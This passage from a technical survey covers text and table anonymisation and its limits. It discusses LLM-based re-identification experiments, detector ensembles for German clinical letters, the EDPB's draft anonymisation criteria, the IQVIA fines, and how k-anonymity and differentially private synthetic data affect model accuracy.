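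The researchers tested it on 53 of the real interviews, chosen because an earlier attack had already identified the speaker or narrowed the search to a few people. They measured usefulness by whether a reader could still connect facts about the speaker with what the speaker said, for instance that a chemist (an invented example) distrusts AI-written references. There were 4,758 such pairs of facts. Three language models then attacked each version:

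| Treatment | People identified, of 53 | Pairs of facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mask names and similar items | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Rewrite once, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Rewrite once, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Earlier iterative rewriting method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Noise on each token, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Noise on each token, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

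AURA found more of the details that could identify people than the earlier method did because it looked for them in each interview separately. When the researchers restricted AURA to a standard list of eight attributes, such as age and occupation, attackers identified 3–14 people. The noise method is the only treatment with a proven privacy guarantee. At ε = 10 per token, it stopped every attack but destroyed all the content the researchers measured. At ε = 140, it stopped fewer attacks and preserved less content than AURA.

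The test was demanding because every interview in it was known to be vulnerable. But the score of 0 came from the weakest of the three attackers, and the strongest identified 6 or 7 people (11–13%). With only 53 interviews, even a score of 0 is compatible with a true re-identification rate of about 5%. The researchers state that AURA offers no formal guarantee.

### German discharge letters

The most reassuring recent result comes from hospital text. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) measured identifier detection, usefulness and re-identification on the same documents, including 400 German discharge letters. They combined 13 programs that detect identifiers and replaced anything that at least one of them flagged. Only one of the 2,800 mentions of people remained in the letters, but 9.5% of the letters still contained an identifier of some kind, such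 as a place.

This caution also led the programs to replace about 13% of the ordinary words. Even so, software that extracts medications from the letters performed only slightly worse. Its score fell by 0.020 from 0.371 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the researchers used all 15 programs they had tested, and the loss was too small to distinguish from zero when they replaced only what most of the programs flagged. Software that sorts passages into sections such as diagnosis or treatment scored 0.749 on the original text. Its score fell by 0.072 when the researchers substituted realistic false names and by 0.038 when they used labels such as "person".

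Next they attacked the letters by matching the most common false names to the most common real surnames, and by comparing the wording around each name to find other letters about the same patient. Neither method identified anyone. An attacker who first trained on labelled examples ranked the right patient first in 0.71% of cases, which is no better than guessing among 207 people. Maier concluded in an October 2026 blog post, *The Text Beside the Image*, that with enough detectors, pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe".

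That conclusion is broader than the evidence from the letters supports. The letters no longer contained real names, so the researchers inserted invented ones, which may be easier to detect. They also left the dates in, although they call dates a route to re-identification. The wording attack succeeded in only 2.73% of cases on the letters before any protection, so its failure afterwards is weak evidence that the protection works.

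The researchers' e-mails from the American company Enron are a better test because the same people appear in many messages. The wording attack ranked the right person first 72% of the time on the original e-mails. After the researchers replaced the identifiers they detected, it succeeded 0.93% of the time without training and 3.94% with training, compared with 0.03% for guessing. When they replaced only what at least two programs flagged, the number of names left in the text rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack's success rose to 5.09%. Detecting more identifiers therefore left fewer names in the text and made the wording attack less successful, which supports using large groups of detection programs.

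How the holder replaces a name can also matter. The researchers gave a language model ten possible names for a person in a European court judgment. It chose correctly 34% of the time when labels replaced the names and 11% when false names did, compared with 10% for guessing. They suspect that the model remembered the published judgments from its training and that the false names misled it. With the German letters, which are not public, it did no better than chance with either method.

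### Why both sets of results can be true

Masking barely slowed the attackers in the AgentDoxx study but stopped nearly all of them in the German study. The studies used different texts, and their attackers had different goals and could look up different information.

A scientist describing a project has probably published it too, but a discharge letter mostly contains blood tests and drug doses, which no website lists beside a patient's name. The attackers in the German study tried to undo the replacement of names, to link documents by their wording, or to choose from ten names. They also did not search the web for events in a patient's life. The detectors might well have removed every name from the cellist's letter, but a newspaper reader could still have recognised her from the fallen lighting rig, and a colleague who knew when she was in hospital could have used the dates.

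Large groups of detectors are therefore a good way to remove identifiers from routine clinical text, but the German result does not justify releasing interviews or detailed case histories after the same treatment. Holders of those texts need something like AURA, and must accept losing about a quarter of the content measured in AURA's own evaluation.

### Why a tested defence can fail later

A small model from April 2025 identified 27% of the people in the 143 masked AgentDoxx interviews, and a model from July 2026 identified 79% from the same text. Some of that difference may reflect the size of the models rather than their age, but a data holder who tested the masked interviews with the small model in 2025 would have badly underestimated the risk a year later. Attackers also gain outside information over time. Li notes that some interviewees described papers still under review, and each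 paper that appears gives attackers something new to match.

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs a re-identification attack on documents whose subjects are known. It uses the results to calculate, for each new document, a list of candidates that will include the true person with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the list for a discharge letter has only three names, the hospital should not release the letter. The 90% guarantee is proven if the new documents resemble those used for calibration and the true person is among the people the attack considers. But it is an average over documents, and it holds only for the attack that the hospital tested. A better attack might narrow a long list to one name.

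Huang and colleagues require a new calibration whenever the model, its instructions or the available web pages change. A hospital can recalibrate before it releases letters, but once others have them, it can only measure how exposed the patients have become.

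## When the law treats a dataset as anonymous

A hospital that has proved a privacy guarantee for its data release, or has attacked the release without success, still has to decide whether the data are legally anonymous. The GDPR applies to data that relate to an identified or identifiable person, and all other data are anonymous. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines update advice from 2014. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October, so the final text may differ.

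### Identifying someone without a name

The EDPB defines identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in some context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. If only one man on a street is wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies him to anyone watching the street on camera. An advertising company identifies a website visitor if it recognises their device by its settings and chooses adverts accordingly, even if it never learns who they are.

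A person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". For a dataset to be anonymous, the chance of this must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero, for example because identification would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work, or because a law forbids it. A ban in a contract does not count as a law. The EDPB warns data holders not to rely on recipients having no motive to identify people, since motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. Depending on who might receive the data, possible attackers include neighbours, rogue employees, journalists, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals.

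An attack must also be reliable to count, but reliably identifying even one person is enough. In one of the EDPB's examples, somebody infers the salaries of everyone in a large organisation but identifies no one, because they are right about only one employee and can't tell which.

### Isolation, linkage and inference

The EDPB proposes three criteria, and data that meet all of them are anonymous.

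No Record Isolation means that the data contain no combination of values unique to one person. No Linkage concerns whether a record can be matched to information about the same person elsewhere. The EDPB expects that opinion survey answers without demographic details would meet this criterion, because nobody has recorded those answers elsewhere.

No Inference means that nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. A specific conclusion is about one identifiable person. A meaningful one could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. If a bank learns from old loans which customers tend to default and then refuses a new applicant, it has not drawn a meaningful inference in this sense, because it learned nothing from the applicant's own record, just as the insurer learned nothing from Anna's. The EDPB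 also applies this criterion to AI models and synthetic data, since someone can query a model with known facts about a person to find out other facts about them.

Here is how four possible releases about the eight patients would fare, if one reads the criteria literally and assumes that attackers can look up whatever they need:

| Release | No Record Isolation | No Linkage | No Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
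| Rows without names | Fails, as every row is unique | Fails, as age and sex match an electoral roll | Fails, as the 31-year-old has migraine |
| 2-anonymous table | Fails for six rows, but not for the two men with cancer | No one-to-one match on age and sex | Fails, as both men aged 46–49 have cancer |
| Exact number of cancer patients | Passes, as there are no rows | Passes | Fails if the attacker knows the other seven diagnoses |
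| Noisy number, ε = 1 | Passes | Passes | Depends on how much change in belief the law allows |

The 2-anonymous table shows why one criterion is not enough. Its only two identical rows belong to the men whose diagnosis it reveals.

Data can fail a criterion and still be anonymous. The row "29–31, F, migraine" is unique in the 2-anonymous table, but a colleague who knows a 31-year-old woman is among the patients still can't tell which of two rows is hers. The holder therefore has to check whether a failure would let anyone identify a person, and may consider who will have the data. In the EDPB's example, a patient's friends could find the patient's record in a research institute's table, but only if they knew the patient was in it. The institute restricts access and concludes that such friends are extremely unlikely to see the table, even after a leak. It could not argue this if it published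 the same table online.

### Anonymous for one team and personal for another

The same file can therefore be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The EU's highest court confirmed this in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not look up the codes. The court held that coded data are not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the SRB still had to tell the commenters who the recipients would be, because it could identify the commenters when it collected the data, whether or not Deloitte could do so later.

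The EDPB applies this ruling to organisations that share data. Suppose the hospital sends coded records to an independent research institute that decides for itself how to use them. The records remain personal data for the hospital, which can identify the patients, but they may be anonymous for the institute. If the hospital instead hires a company to train a model under its instructions, the records are personal data for that company too, even if it could not identify anyone. Otherwise, a hospital could avoid its duties by outsourcing the work.

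The institute can lose this status by sharing the records. If it is reasonably likely to pass them to a third party, and nobody can rule out that the third party could identify patients, the EDPB would treat the records as personal data for the transfer, for the third party and indirectly for the institute. A team that plans to publish its training data therefore has to consider whether the public could identify people in it, as well as whether its own staff could.

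In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing this rule as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the GDPR's new definition, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the people concerned, and would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify them. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers not to adopt the definition, arguing that it goes further than the court did. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would both have to agree to the change. If they did, the institute could pass on its coded records without the records becoming personal data in its own hands, but a recipient able to identify patients would still have to follow the GDPR.

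### One exposed patient, and anonymity that lapses

Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for each person in it, though some people may be better protected than others. Suppose coarsening protects 9,999 of the 10,000 patients in a file, but a reader could recognise the other one by her rare combination of diseases. The whole file then counts as personal data unless the holder takes out her record and handles it separately. A low average risk is not enough, whether the release is a table, a trained model or synthetic data.

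Anonymous data become personal again if better techniques or new outside information raise the chance of identification above an insignificant level, and anyone still using the data must then comply with the GDPR. The EDPB recommends that holders reassess their data periodically and leave a safety margin. It expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster, as they did in the experiments on interviews.

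A k-anonymous table is vulnerable to this kind of change, whereas the ε of a differentially private release holds whatever attackers learn later.

### John Smith's record

To judge whether an inference about someone depends on that person's data, the EDPB suggests producing the release twice, once from the full dataset and once without that person's records. In a footnote's example, if an inference about John Smith works equally well with both versions, it comes from information about the population at large rather than from his data.

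Differential privacy makes a similar comparison but puts a limit, ε, on how much the two releases may differ. The EDPB writes that the inference should lead to a "significantly different" belief, one that somebody might act on, but gives no number. An insurer might well ignore a change in its belief from 50% to 52%, the largest that ε = 0.1 allows, but act on a change to 73%, which ε = 1 allows. A holder who publishes at ε = 1 therefore can't tell from the draft whether the release is anonymous.

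The EDPB's comparison tests one inference at a time in one dataset, so a data holder would have to repeat it for every conclusion an attacker might draw. A proof of differential privacy covers all these inferences at once, for every possible dataset. If ε is small enough, the proof should be strong evidence that a release meets the No Inference criterion.

The EDPB's test and differential privacy can also remove different data. The EDPB's test removes everything that relates to John, so a guarantee that covers only one hospital visit, or one passage of training text, does not match it. If someone uses his siblings' records to judge his risk of an inherited disease, those records may also relate to him, and the test might remove them too. That would make it stricter than differential privacy, which allows inferences from relatives' records.

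### Singling out someone in a k-anonymous table

In their 2014 advice, the regulators said that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, meaning isolating one person's record in a dataset, but that differential privacy only might remove it. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim argued nearly the opposite in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2020).

Anyone can single a person out by luck. If a dataset describes 365 people whose birthdays fall at random, "born on 15 April" has about a 37% chance of fitting exactly one of them, and an attacker can try it without seeing any released data. Cohen and Nissim therefore count an attack only if it uses a description so rare that a blind guess would almost never fit anyone in the data.

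A k-anonymous table with many columns helps an attacker to find such a description. Suppose five records share the same ranges in 20 columns, and almost nobody else in the population fits all 20. The attacker knows that this description fits five people in the data. He then adds a condition that each of them has a one-in-five chance of meeting, such as a birthday between 1 January and 14 March. The probability that exactly one of the five meets it is

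5 × (1/5) × (4/5)⁴ ≈ 41%

For larger k, the probability falls towards 37%. Without the table, he would have had almost no chance of writing a description this rare that fits one person in the data.

With a differentially private release, the attacker's chance stays low. Let w be the probability that a random person fits his description. If he chose the description without using John's record, John would fit it with probability w. Adding John's record to the data can raise this to at most e^ε × w + δ. Over n people, the chance of singling anyone out is therefore at most

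n × (e^ε × w + δ)

For a dataset of 10,000 people, δ = 0 and a description that fits one person in a billion, the upper limit on the probability of singling someone out is about 1 in 37,000 at ε = 1 and 3% at ε = 8. At ε = 12 the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit. The claim that differential privacy prevents singling out therefore holds only when ε is small.

Defenders of k-anonymity can object that the attacker has only a description that probably fits one person, and does not know who that person is or whether the attack worked. As Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez stress, someone who starts with a known patient's age and sex still faces at least k candidate rows. The attack also assumes that records are drawn independently from a population whose make-up the attacker roughly knows, and that the table has enough columns to make a group's description rare. It does not work on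 the eight patients because "women aged 29–31" describes far too many people.

Cohen and Nissim accept part of this, since they describe protection against singling out as necessary but not sufficient for anonymity. Cohen later addressed another part with downcoding attacks, which recover coarsened values and do not depend on adding an arbitrary condition. A 41% chance of success, with no way for the attacker to check whether it worked, would probably not meet the EDPB's requirement for a reliable result. Cohen and Nissim's argument refutes the claim that k-anonymity removes the risk entirely, but it does not prove that every k-anonymous table is personal data.

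### Eighteen identifiers or an expert

American health law sets a more predictable test. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital can treat data as de-identified if it uses either of two methods.

Safe Harbor, the first method, requires the hospital to remove 18 types of identifier. They include names, phone numbers, record numbers, photographs, ages above 89, all dates more exact than a year, and places smaller than a state. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The hospital must also not actually know that someone could use what remains to identify a patient. Under the second method, an expert in statistics determines and documents that there is only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could use reasonably available information to identify anyone. The rule does not set a numerical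 limit for that risk.

The table of eight patients could pass Safe Harbor because it contains only ages below 90, sex and diagnoses, but it would fail all three of the EDPB's criteria. Safe Harbor works best for demographic details, since very few Americans are unique by sex, year of birth and broad area. But it does not limit the number of diagnoses and drugs in a record, and a long medical history can be unique by itself.

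HIPAA also allows a hospital to keep a code on each record, as long as the hospital does not derive the code from information about the patient or reveal how to trace it back. European regulators have treated such codes much more strictly.

### IQVIA's patient databases

IQVIA is a multinational company that analyses health data, partly for drug companies. In May 2026 the French privacy regulator, the CNIL, fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million over two databases, one with data from about 14,000 pharmacies and the other from several thousand doctors. The databases together covered tens of millions of people. According to the CNIL's *Health data* (2026), IQVIA argued after the SRB ruling that the data were anonymous and that data protection rules did not apply.

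The CNIL rejected IQVIA's argument that the data were anonymous. Each patient had a unique code that made it possible to follow their care over time. The records were also very detailed, and those in the doctors' database included diagnoses, allergies, weight, number of children and sick leave. Someone could also identify patients by combining the records with public information. The CNIL added that before the SRB ruling, IQVIA had never disputed that the data were personal and had asked the regulator for permission to process them. The CNIL fined IQVIA for breaking the conditions of that permission and for failing to inform people, including pharmacy customers.

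In September 2026 the Italian regulator, the Garante, fined IQVIA's Italian subsidiary €7 million over a database covering roughly a million patients of 800 family doctors. The records went back to 2001, according to imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026). EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), an English summary of the decision, explains that a permanent code, combined with year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location data, made it possible to single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonable means.

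The Italian database also held information, including names and addresses, that directly identified about 3,370 patients. These patients were about 0.3% of the total, but under the EDPB's draft even one identifiable patient would make an undivided database personal data.

In *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, a commentary on the Italian decision, Hennis (2026) reports that IQVIA had also relied on a k-anonymity risk assessment, which gave a final value of 3. The Garante replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes and can leave a risk of singling people out. If that account is accurate, the regulator found the same weakness Cohen had found in the edX data.

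Unlike Deloitte, IQVIA could not present itself as a mere recipient of coded data. According to Rijo's *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (2026), IQVIA commissioned the add-on that extracted records from the doctors' software, and paid for that software so that the doctors got it free. The Garante held IQVIA responsible from the moment of collection. The company has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

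Neither regulator's published summary describes anyone identifying a patient from the coded records, but the possibility was enough for both decisions. The decisions do not show how a regulator would treat an independent research team that received a short, coarse table and had no part in collecting it. The Garante allowed IQVIA either to make its own processing lawful or to have the doctors anonymise the records themselves under safeguards that the regulator set. Under the EDPB's draft, the second option would help only if the doctors also broke up the long histories, because a permanent code attached to years of prescriptions could still single out a patient.

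## How much accuracy anonymisation costs

Coarsening ages or breaking up long patient histories can make a dataset anonymous, but it removes information that a model could have learned from. How much this loss matters depends on what people want to do with the data. Researchers measure utility in three ways.

Similarity measures compare the release with the original data, for instance by counting the values the holder coarsened or measuring how much the share of each diagnosis has changed. Query error is the difference between the answers calculated from the two datasets for the same statistical question, such as how many women over 50 have diabetes. To measure model accuracy, researchers train one model on the release and another on the original data, then test both on real records that were not used to train either. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025), a survey, describes this comparison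 as a common test of synthetic tables.

### A similar table can train a poor model

Similarity between the anonymised and original data is a poor guide to how well models will work, though it is convenient because the data holder can calculate it without knowing what analysts will do with the data.

One popular measure for k-anonymous tables adds up the squares of the group sizes, and a lower total counts as better. Mondrian's 2-anonymous version of the hospital's table has four groups of two, so it scores 4 × 2² = 16. If the hospital instead paired the youngest patient with the oldest, the second youngest with the second oldest, and so on, the new table would also score 16. But its age ranges would be 24–58, 27–52, 29–49 and 31–46, with midpoints all between 38.5 and 41, and every pair would contain a man and a woman. Mondrian's table shows that both cancer patients are men in their late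 forties, while a model trained on the new table could learn almost nothing about who gets cancer.

More careful measures of similarity can mislead too. In *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured all three kinds of utility for eight programs that generate differentially private synthetic tables. The paper's similarity error compares how often values and combinations of values occur in the synthetic and real data. The table below gives results for four of the programs on American census data at ε = 1, where the task was to predict income. The last row shows how well one part of the real data matches and predicts another.

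| Source of the training data | Similarity error | Query error | Model's score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivSyn | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.39 |
| Private-GSD | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| RAP++ | 0.24 | 0.005 | 0.73 |
| AIM | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.78 |
| Real data | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.79 |

PrivSyn's table resembled the real data much more closely than Private-GSD's or RAP++'s and answered queries more accurately, but models trained on it performed far worse. PrivSyn adjusts its records to match one small summary table at a time. Chen and colleagues suspect that this loses relationships across the whole dataset that a model needs. AIM did well on all three measures, so a nearly perfect match seems to help, but a moderately good match is weak evidence that models trained on the data will perform well.

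The measures can also move in opposite directions. Before generating data, these programs group the values in numerical columns into bins. When Chen and colleagues used fewer bins on their most complex dataset, most of the programs produced data that trained better models but gave slightly less accurate answers to queries. Fewer bins need less noise, which helps a model learn broad patterns, but queries often depend on exact values.

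Work on k-anonymity gives similar results. Wei and colleagues grouped records in a way that lost less detail than two existing algorithms, but models trained on the data performed only about as well as before.

### Blurring the column that matters

Anonymisation can distort most of a table with little effect on a model's accuracy if it spares the columns the model relies on. Slijepčević and colleagues showed this in 2021 with four datasets: 45,222 people from Adult, 20,640 records of Californian housing, 1,473 Indonesian women surveyed about contraception, and 830 lumps found in mammograms. They applied four k-anonymisation algorithms, with k from 2 to 100, and trained four kinds of classifier on the results. They also coarsened the test records.

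They reported the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of a model's positive answers that are right, with recall (R), the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model can be fairly accurate and still be useless. About three quarters of the people in the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts this for everyone is right about 75% of the time. But it finds none of the high earners, so its F1 score for them is zero.

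On Adult, three of the four algorithms, including Mondrian, barely reduced the F1 score even at k = 100. The exception was Optimal Lattice Anonymization (OLA), which coarsens every value in a column to the same level and can also delete a few records. At k = 85, OLA replaced every marital status with a single value, and the F1 score of the random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, fell more than at any other k. XGBoost, another tree-based classifier, did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Being married was more strongly correlated with high income than any other value in the table (0.45, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The score also dropped at smaller values of k whenever OLA reduced education to a single value.

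By contrast, OLA deleted more and more records as k rose from 62 to 84, but the model's score did not change. A similarity measure would have recorded a steady loss over that range.

Mondrian had the same weakness on other data. In the Californian housing records, the task was to predict whether a place was inland or near the ocean. When k rose from 78 to 79, Mondrian stopped recording latitude, and the F1 score fell by as much as 17%. In the mammogram data, the score dropped sharply at k = 59, even though the number of groups rose from five to seven. Mondrian had kept more detail about age but none about the shape of the lump, so the new groups mixed benign and malignant cases.

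The size of the Adult dataset probably explains why anonymisation reduced accuracy so little. With k = 100, its 45,222 records can form up to 452 groups, while 830 mammogram records can form at most eight. A k that barely affects accuracy on a national survey may therefore make a small clinic's records too coarse to be useful.

A data holder who knows what analysts want to predict can keep the most predictive columns detailed and coarsen the others. Slijepčević and colleagues recommend choosing the coarsening this way, judging each option by the performance of the trained model instead of a general measure of lost detail. This works less well for a public release, because people will use the data for purposes the holder did not foresee and may need the columns that the holder coarsened.

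Some of the lost accuracy can come from how analysts handle coarsened values. In their first experiments, Slijepčević and colleagues let the software treat a range such as "1–5" as a word. Models scored worst at small values of k and improved as k rose, apparently because there were fewer distinct ranges to learn. Replacing each range with its average fixed the problem.

### Coarse data in training, in use, or in both

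Lange and colleagues measured how much of the lost accuracy analysts can recover by preparing the data well. They used Adult and three other datasets, ranging from 1,000 credit applicants to 381,000 census respondents. They made versions of each dataset that kept either two thirds or one third of the values exact, chosen at random in every column. In half of these versions they deleted all the other values, and in the other half they coarsened some and deleted the rest.

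Each score is the F1 score averaged over the two possible answers to a question. A program that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.33 if the two answers are equally common, and 0.43 if the answer it gives is three times as common as the other. Models trained and tested on the original data averaged 0.77. The table shows the averages on anonymised data.

| How the analyst treats coarsened and missing values | Coarse in training, exact in use | Exact in training, coarse in use | Coarse in both |
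|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them as they are | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Coarsens all the other values to match | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Fills in the column's average or commonest value | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Has a language model fill them in | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Expands them into the possible exact values | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

A hospital might train a model on anonymised records and then use it on its own patients, whose exact details it has. If the records are used as they are, the model scores 0.42, hardly better than giving everyone the same answer, because it has learned from categories such as "30–39" and can't properly use an exact age of 34. Expanding the coarsened values before training, with the method that weights each possible version of a row, raises the score to 0.74. Most of the apparent loss of accuracy here therefore came from the mismatch in format, and only 0.03 remained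 after Lange and colleagues corrected it.

Blurred answers reduce accuracy more when people give them to a finished model than when they are used to train one. Even the best way of preparing the data then scored only 0.62. One likely reason is that errors about individuals partly cancel out over thousands of training records, but a prediction about one person depends on that person's own values. When the data were blurred at both stages, the model could score 0.69 without any preparation, because it was used on the same kinds of values it was trained on.

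These scores have to be set against the protection that people received. Lange and colleagues estimated re-identification risk by dividing the number of distinct rows in a table by the total number of rows. For the eight patients, the risk is 8/8 = 1 with exact ages and 4/8 = 0.5 in the 2-anonymous table, if only age and sex count. The researchers counted every column as a quasi-identifier, with these results:

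| Values kept exact | Values coarsened | Values deleted | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.87 |
| 66% | 17% | 17% | 0.87 |
| 66% | 0% | 34% | 0.86 |
| 33% | 33% | 34% | 0.81 |
| 33% | 0% | 67% | 0.76 |
| 0% | 66% | 34% | 0.38 |

By this measure, the mixes that kept models accurate gave people little or no extra protection. The risk fell by more than half only when no exact values remained. With that mix, even the best methods scored up to 31% lower than on the original data.

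The risk figures are too high, as the researchers acknowledge. In the employment data, the measured risk rose from 0.51 to 0.58 after they coarsened or deleted a third of the values, although removing detail cannot help an attacker. The measure treats "34" and "30–39" as different values, so a row with an unusual mix of exact and coarse entries counts as unique even if it fits many people. But it isn't safe to assume the risk is low. When a third of the values stay exact, a row of Adult keeps about four exact values out of 13 on average, and an attacker who knows those four may need nothing else to identify the person. Nobody has proved a limit on how much such a table reveals.

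Coarsening all the training data reduced accuracy less when the people using the model also coarsened their data. For unprepared data that were coarse in both training and prediction, the average score was 0.69 whether or not Lange and colleagues included the mix with no exact values. Accuracy fell most when a model trained on exact data made predictions from fully coarsened records. A data holder who needs strong coarsening can therefore limit the loss by keeping the data in the same form for training and prediction.

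### Private synthetic tables at several values of ε

Recent results for differentially private synthetic tables are much better than Slijepčević and colleagues expected. They left differential privacy out of their comparison because it seemed unable to give acceptable accuracy at values of ε that protect people. Chen and colleagues trained models on private synthetic data and tested them on real records. The table below shows their results for AIM, which draws new records from noisy summary tables. The last column shows the score of models trained on the real data.

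| Dataset | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (US census) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Employment (US census) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Bank customers | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Loans | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Particle collisions | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

At ε = 1, the loss ranged from 0.01 on the census data to 0.08 on the particle collision data, which does not describe people but has complicated numerical columns. Raising ε from 1 to 5 improved the average by only about 0.01 and made the guarantee much weaker. At a 1% false alarm rate, an attacker can detect at most 2.7% of participants at ε = 1, but up to 99.3% at ε = 5. For tables like these, a data holder who uses AIM has little reason to choose ε = 5.

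The choice of program mattered far more than ε. TabDDPM, the diffusion model, averaged only 0.38 at ε = 1 and 0.39 at ε = 5. Without added noise, it is one of the best table generators, but it is also the one that memorised individuals in Golob and colleagues' tests. When Chen and colleagues added noise to its training, it failed to learn the data properly.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, also chose AIM as the leading method of its kind and tested it on four datasets with ε from 0.05 to 20. They found that private synthetic data can reduce both a model's accuracy and its fairness between groups.

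AIM's good results depend on public information about the columns and on a large dataset. Chen and colleagues assumed that the possible values of every column were public. This is reasonable for a census with a published codebook, but a hospital that took these values from its own records would break the privacy guarantee. A clinic with a few hundred patients should expect a much larger loss of accuracy than a census bureau, because the same noise distorts small counts more.

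AIM can also be slow. On the particle data it took 18 minutes with 100 equal bins for each numerical column, and more than 11 hours with a method that chose fewer bins to suit the data. The longer run improved the model's score by only 0.02.

### Is a k-anonymous table better than deleting columns?

All these experiments compare anonymised data with the original. A holder could also delete the quasi-identifiers, and k-anonymity compares much less favourably with that option. The hospital could publish diagnoses and lengths of stay without age or sex. An attacker who knows only age and sex, as k-anonymity assumes, could then not link anyone to a diagnosis. Deleting the diagnoses and keeping age and sex would protect the patients equally well.

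Brickell and Shmatikov (2008) argued in *The Cost of Privacy* that a k-anonymous table is worth publishing only if it is more useful than simple alternatives, such as a table without quasi-identifiers. If analysts learn as much from that table, including coarsened quasi-identifiers adds risk for no benefit. Brickell and Shmatikov tested this on the Adult dataset by comparing how much the coarsened quasi-identifiers improved the accuracy of an attacker's guesses about a sensitive attribute with how much they improved the accuracy of a researcher's predictions.

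In one experiment, the sensitive attribute was marital status and the quasi-identifiers were age, occupation and education. With the quasi-identifiers deleted, an attacker could guess marital status correctly 46.6% of the time, while a researcher using the remaining columns could predict it 58.3% of the time. Publishing coarsened quasi-identifiers instead raised the attacker's accuracy much more than the researcher's.

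In another experiment, occupation was sensitive and the quasi-identifiers were age, sex and race. Without them, the attacker was right 13.3% of the time. The table shows how much each release added:

| Release | Attacker's gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Exact age, sex and race | 10.3 |
| k-anonymity, k = 10 | 9.6 |
| k-anonymity, k = 1,000 | 8.9 |
| l-diversity, l = 5 | 9.4 |
| l-diversity, l = 10 | 4.0 |
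| t-closeness, t = 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Age, sex and race deleted | 0 |

In Brickell and Shmatikov's experiment, a model trained on the full original data predicted marital status correctly 69.5% of the time, and one trained without the occupation column did so 69.3% of the time. Anonymisation could therefore gain at most 0.2 percentage points over deleting that column, and in practice the anonymised tables did worse than that. Brickell and Shmatikov concluded that coarsening a table enough to protect people even slightly leaves it almost worthless for training models.

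They did construct an artificial table that had full privacy and full utility after anonymisation. In it, some outcomes depended on the combination of a quasi-identifier and the sensitive attribute, and neither predicted them alone. They doubted that real data often look like this.

Li and Li (2009), in *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, replied that the comparison was unfair by design. Before receiving any quasi-identifiers, the researcher could already predict well from columns that the attacker did not know, while the attacker had almost no information. Anonymised quasi-identifiers were therefore bound to help the attacker more, and Li and Li remarked that no experiment was needed to show this.

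They also argued that gains in privacy and utility are different kinds of quantity. Suppose a release shows that half the people near a small town have cancer. That may hurt the residents when they buy insurance, but it may also lead someone to find and remove a source of pollution. If a release instead shows that one of two particular people has cancer, it harms both, and researchers learn nothing from it. Privacy also has to hold for each person separately, so the worst case matters, whereas small pieces of useful knowledge add up. By this standard, Brickell and Shmatikov's average gain understated the danger to the most exposed people, and their single prediction task understated the benefits.

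Li and Li therefore measured utility as a loss compared with the original data. They considered every group that quasi-identifiers could describe, such as men over 40, if it made up at least 5% of the people in Adult. For each group, they estimated the mix of occupations from the release and calculated its distance from the true mix. Deleting all the quasi-identifiers gave an average loss of 0.05. The anonymised tables lost less than 0.04 in every case and less than 0.02 in many, so they always avoided more than a fifth of the loss from deletion and often more than three fifths. Of the privacy rules they compared, t-closeness gave the best combination of privacy and utility. Anonymised tables also answered queries about large groups more accurately than queries about small ones.

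In their reply, Li and Li defend anonymised tables as a source of statistics, but not as training data for predicting the sensitive attribute. They left prediction out of their measure because a release that stops an attacker from inferring people's occupations also limits how well any model can predict those occupations. The two papers agree on this point.

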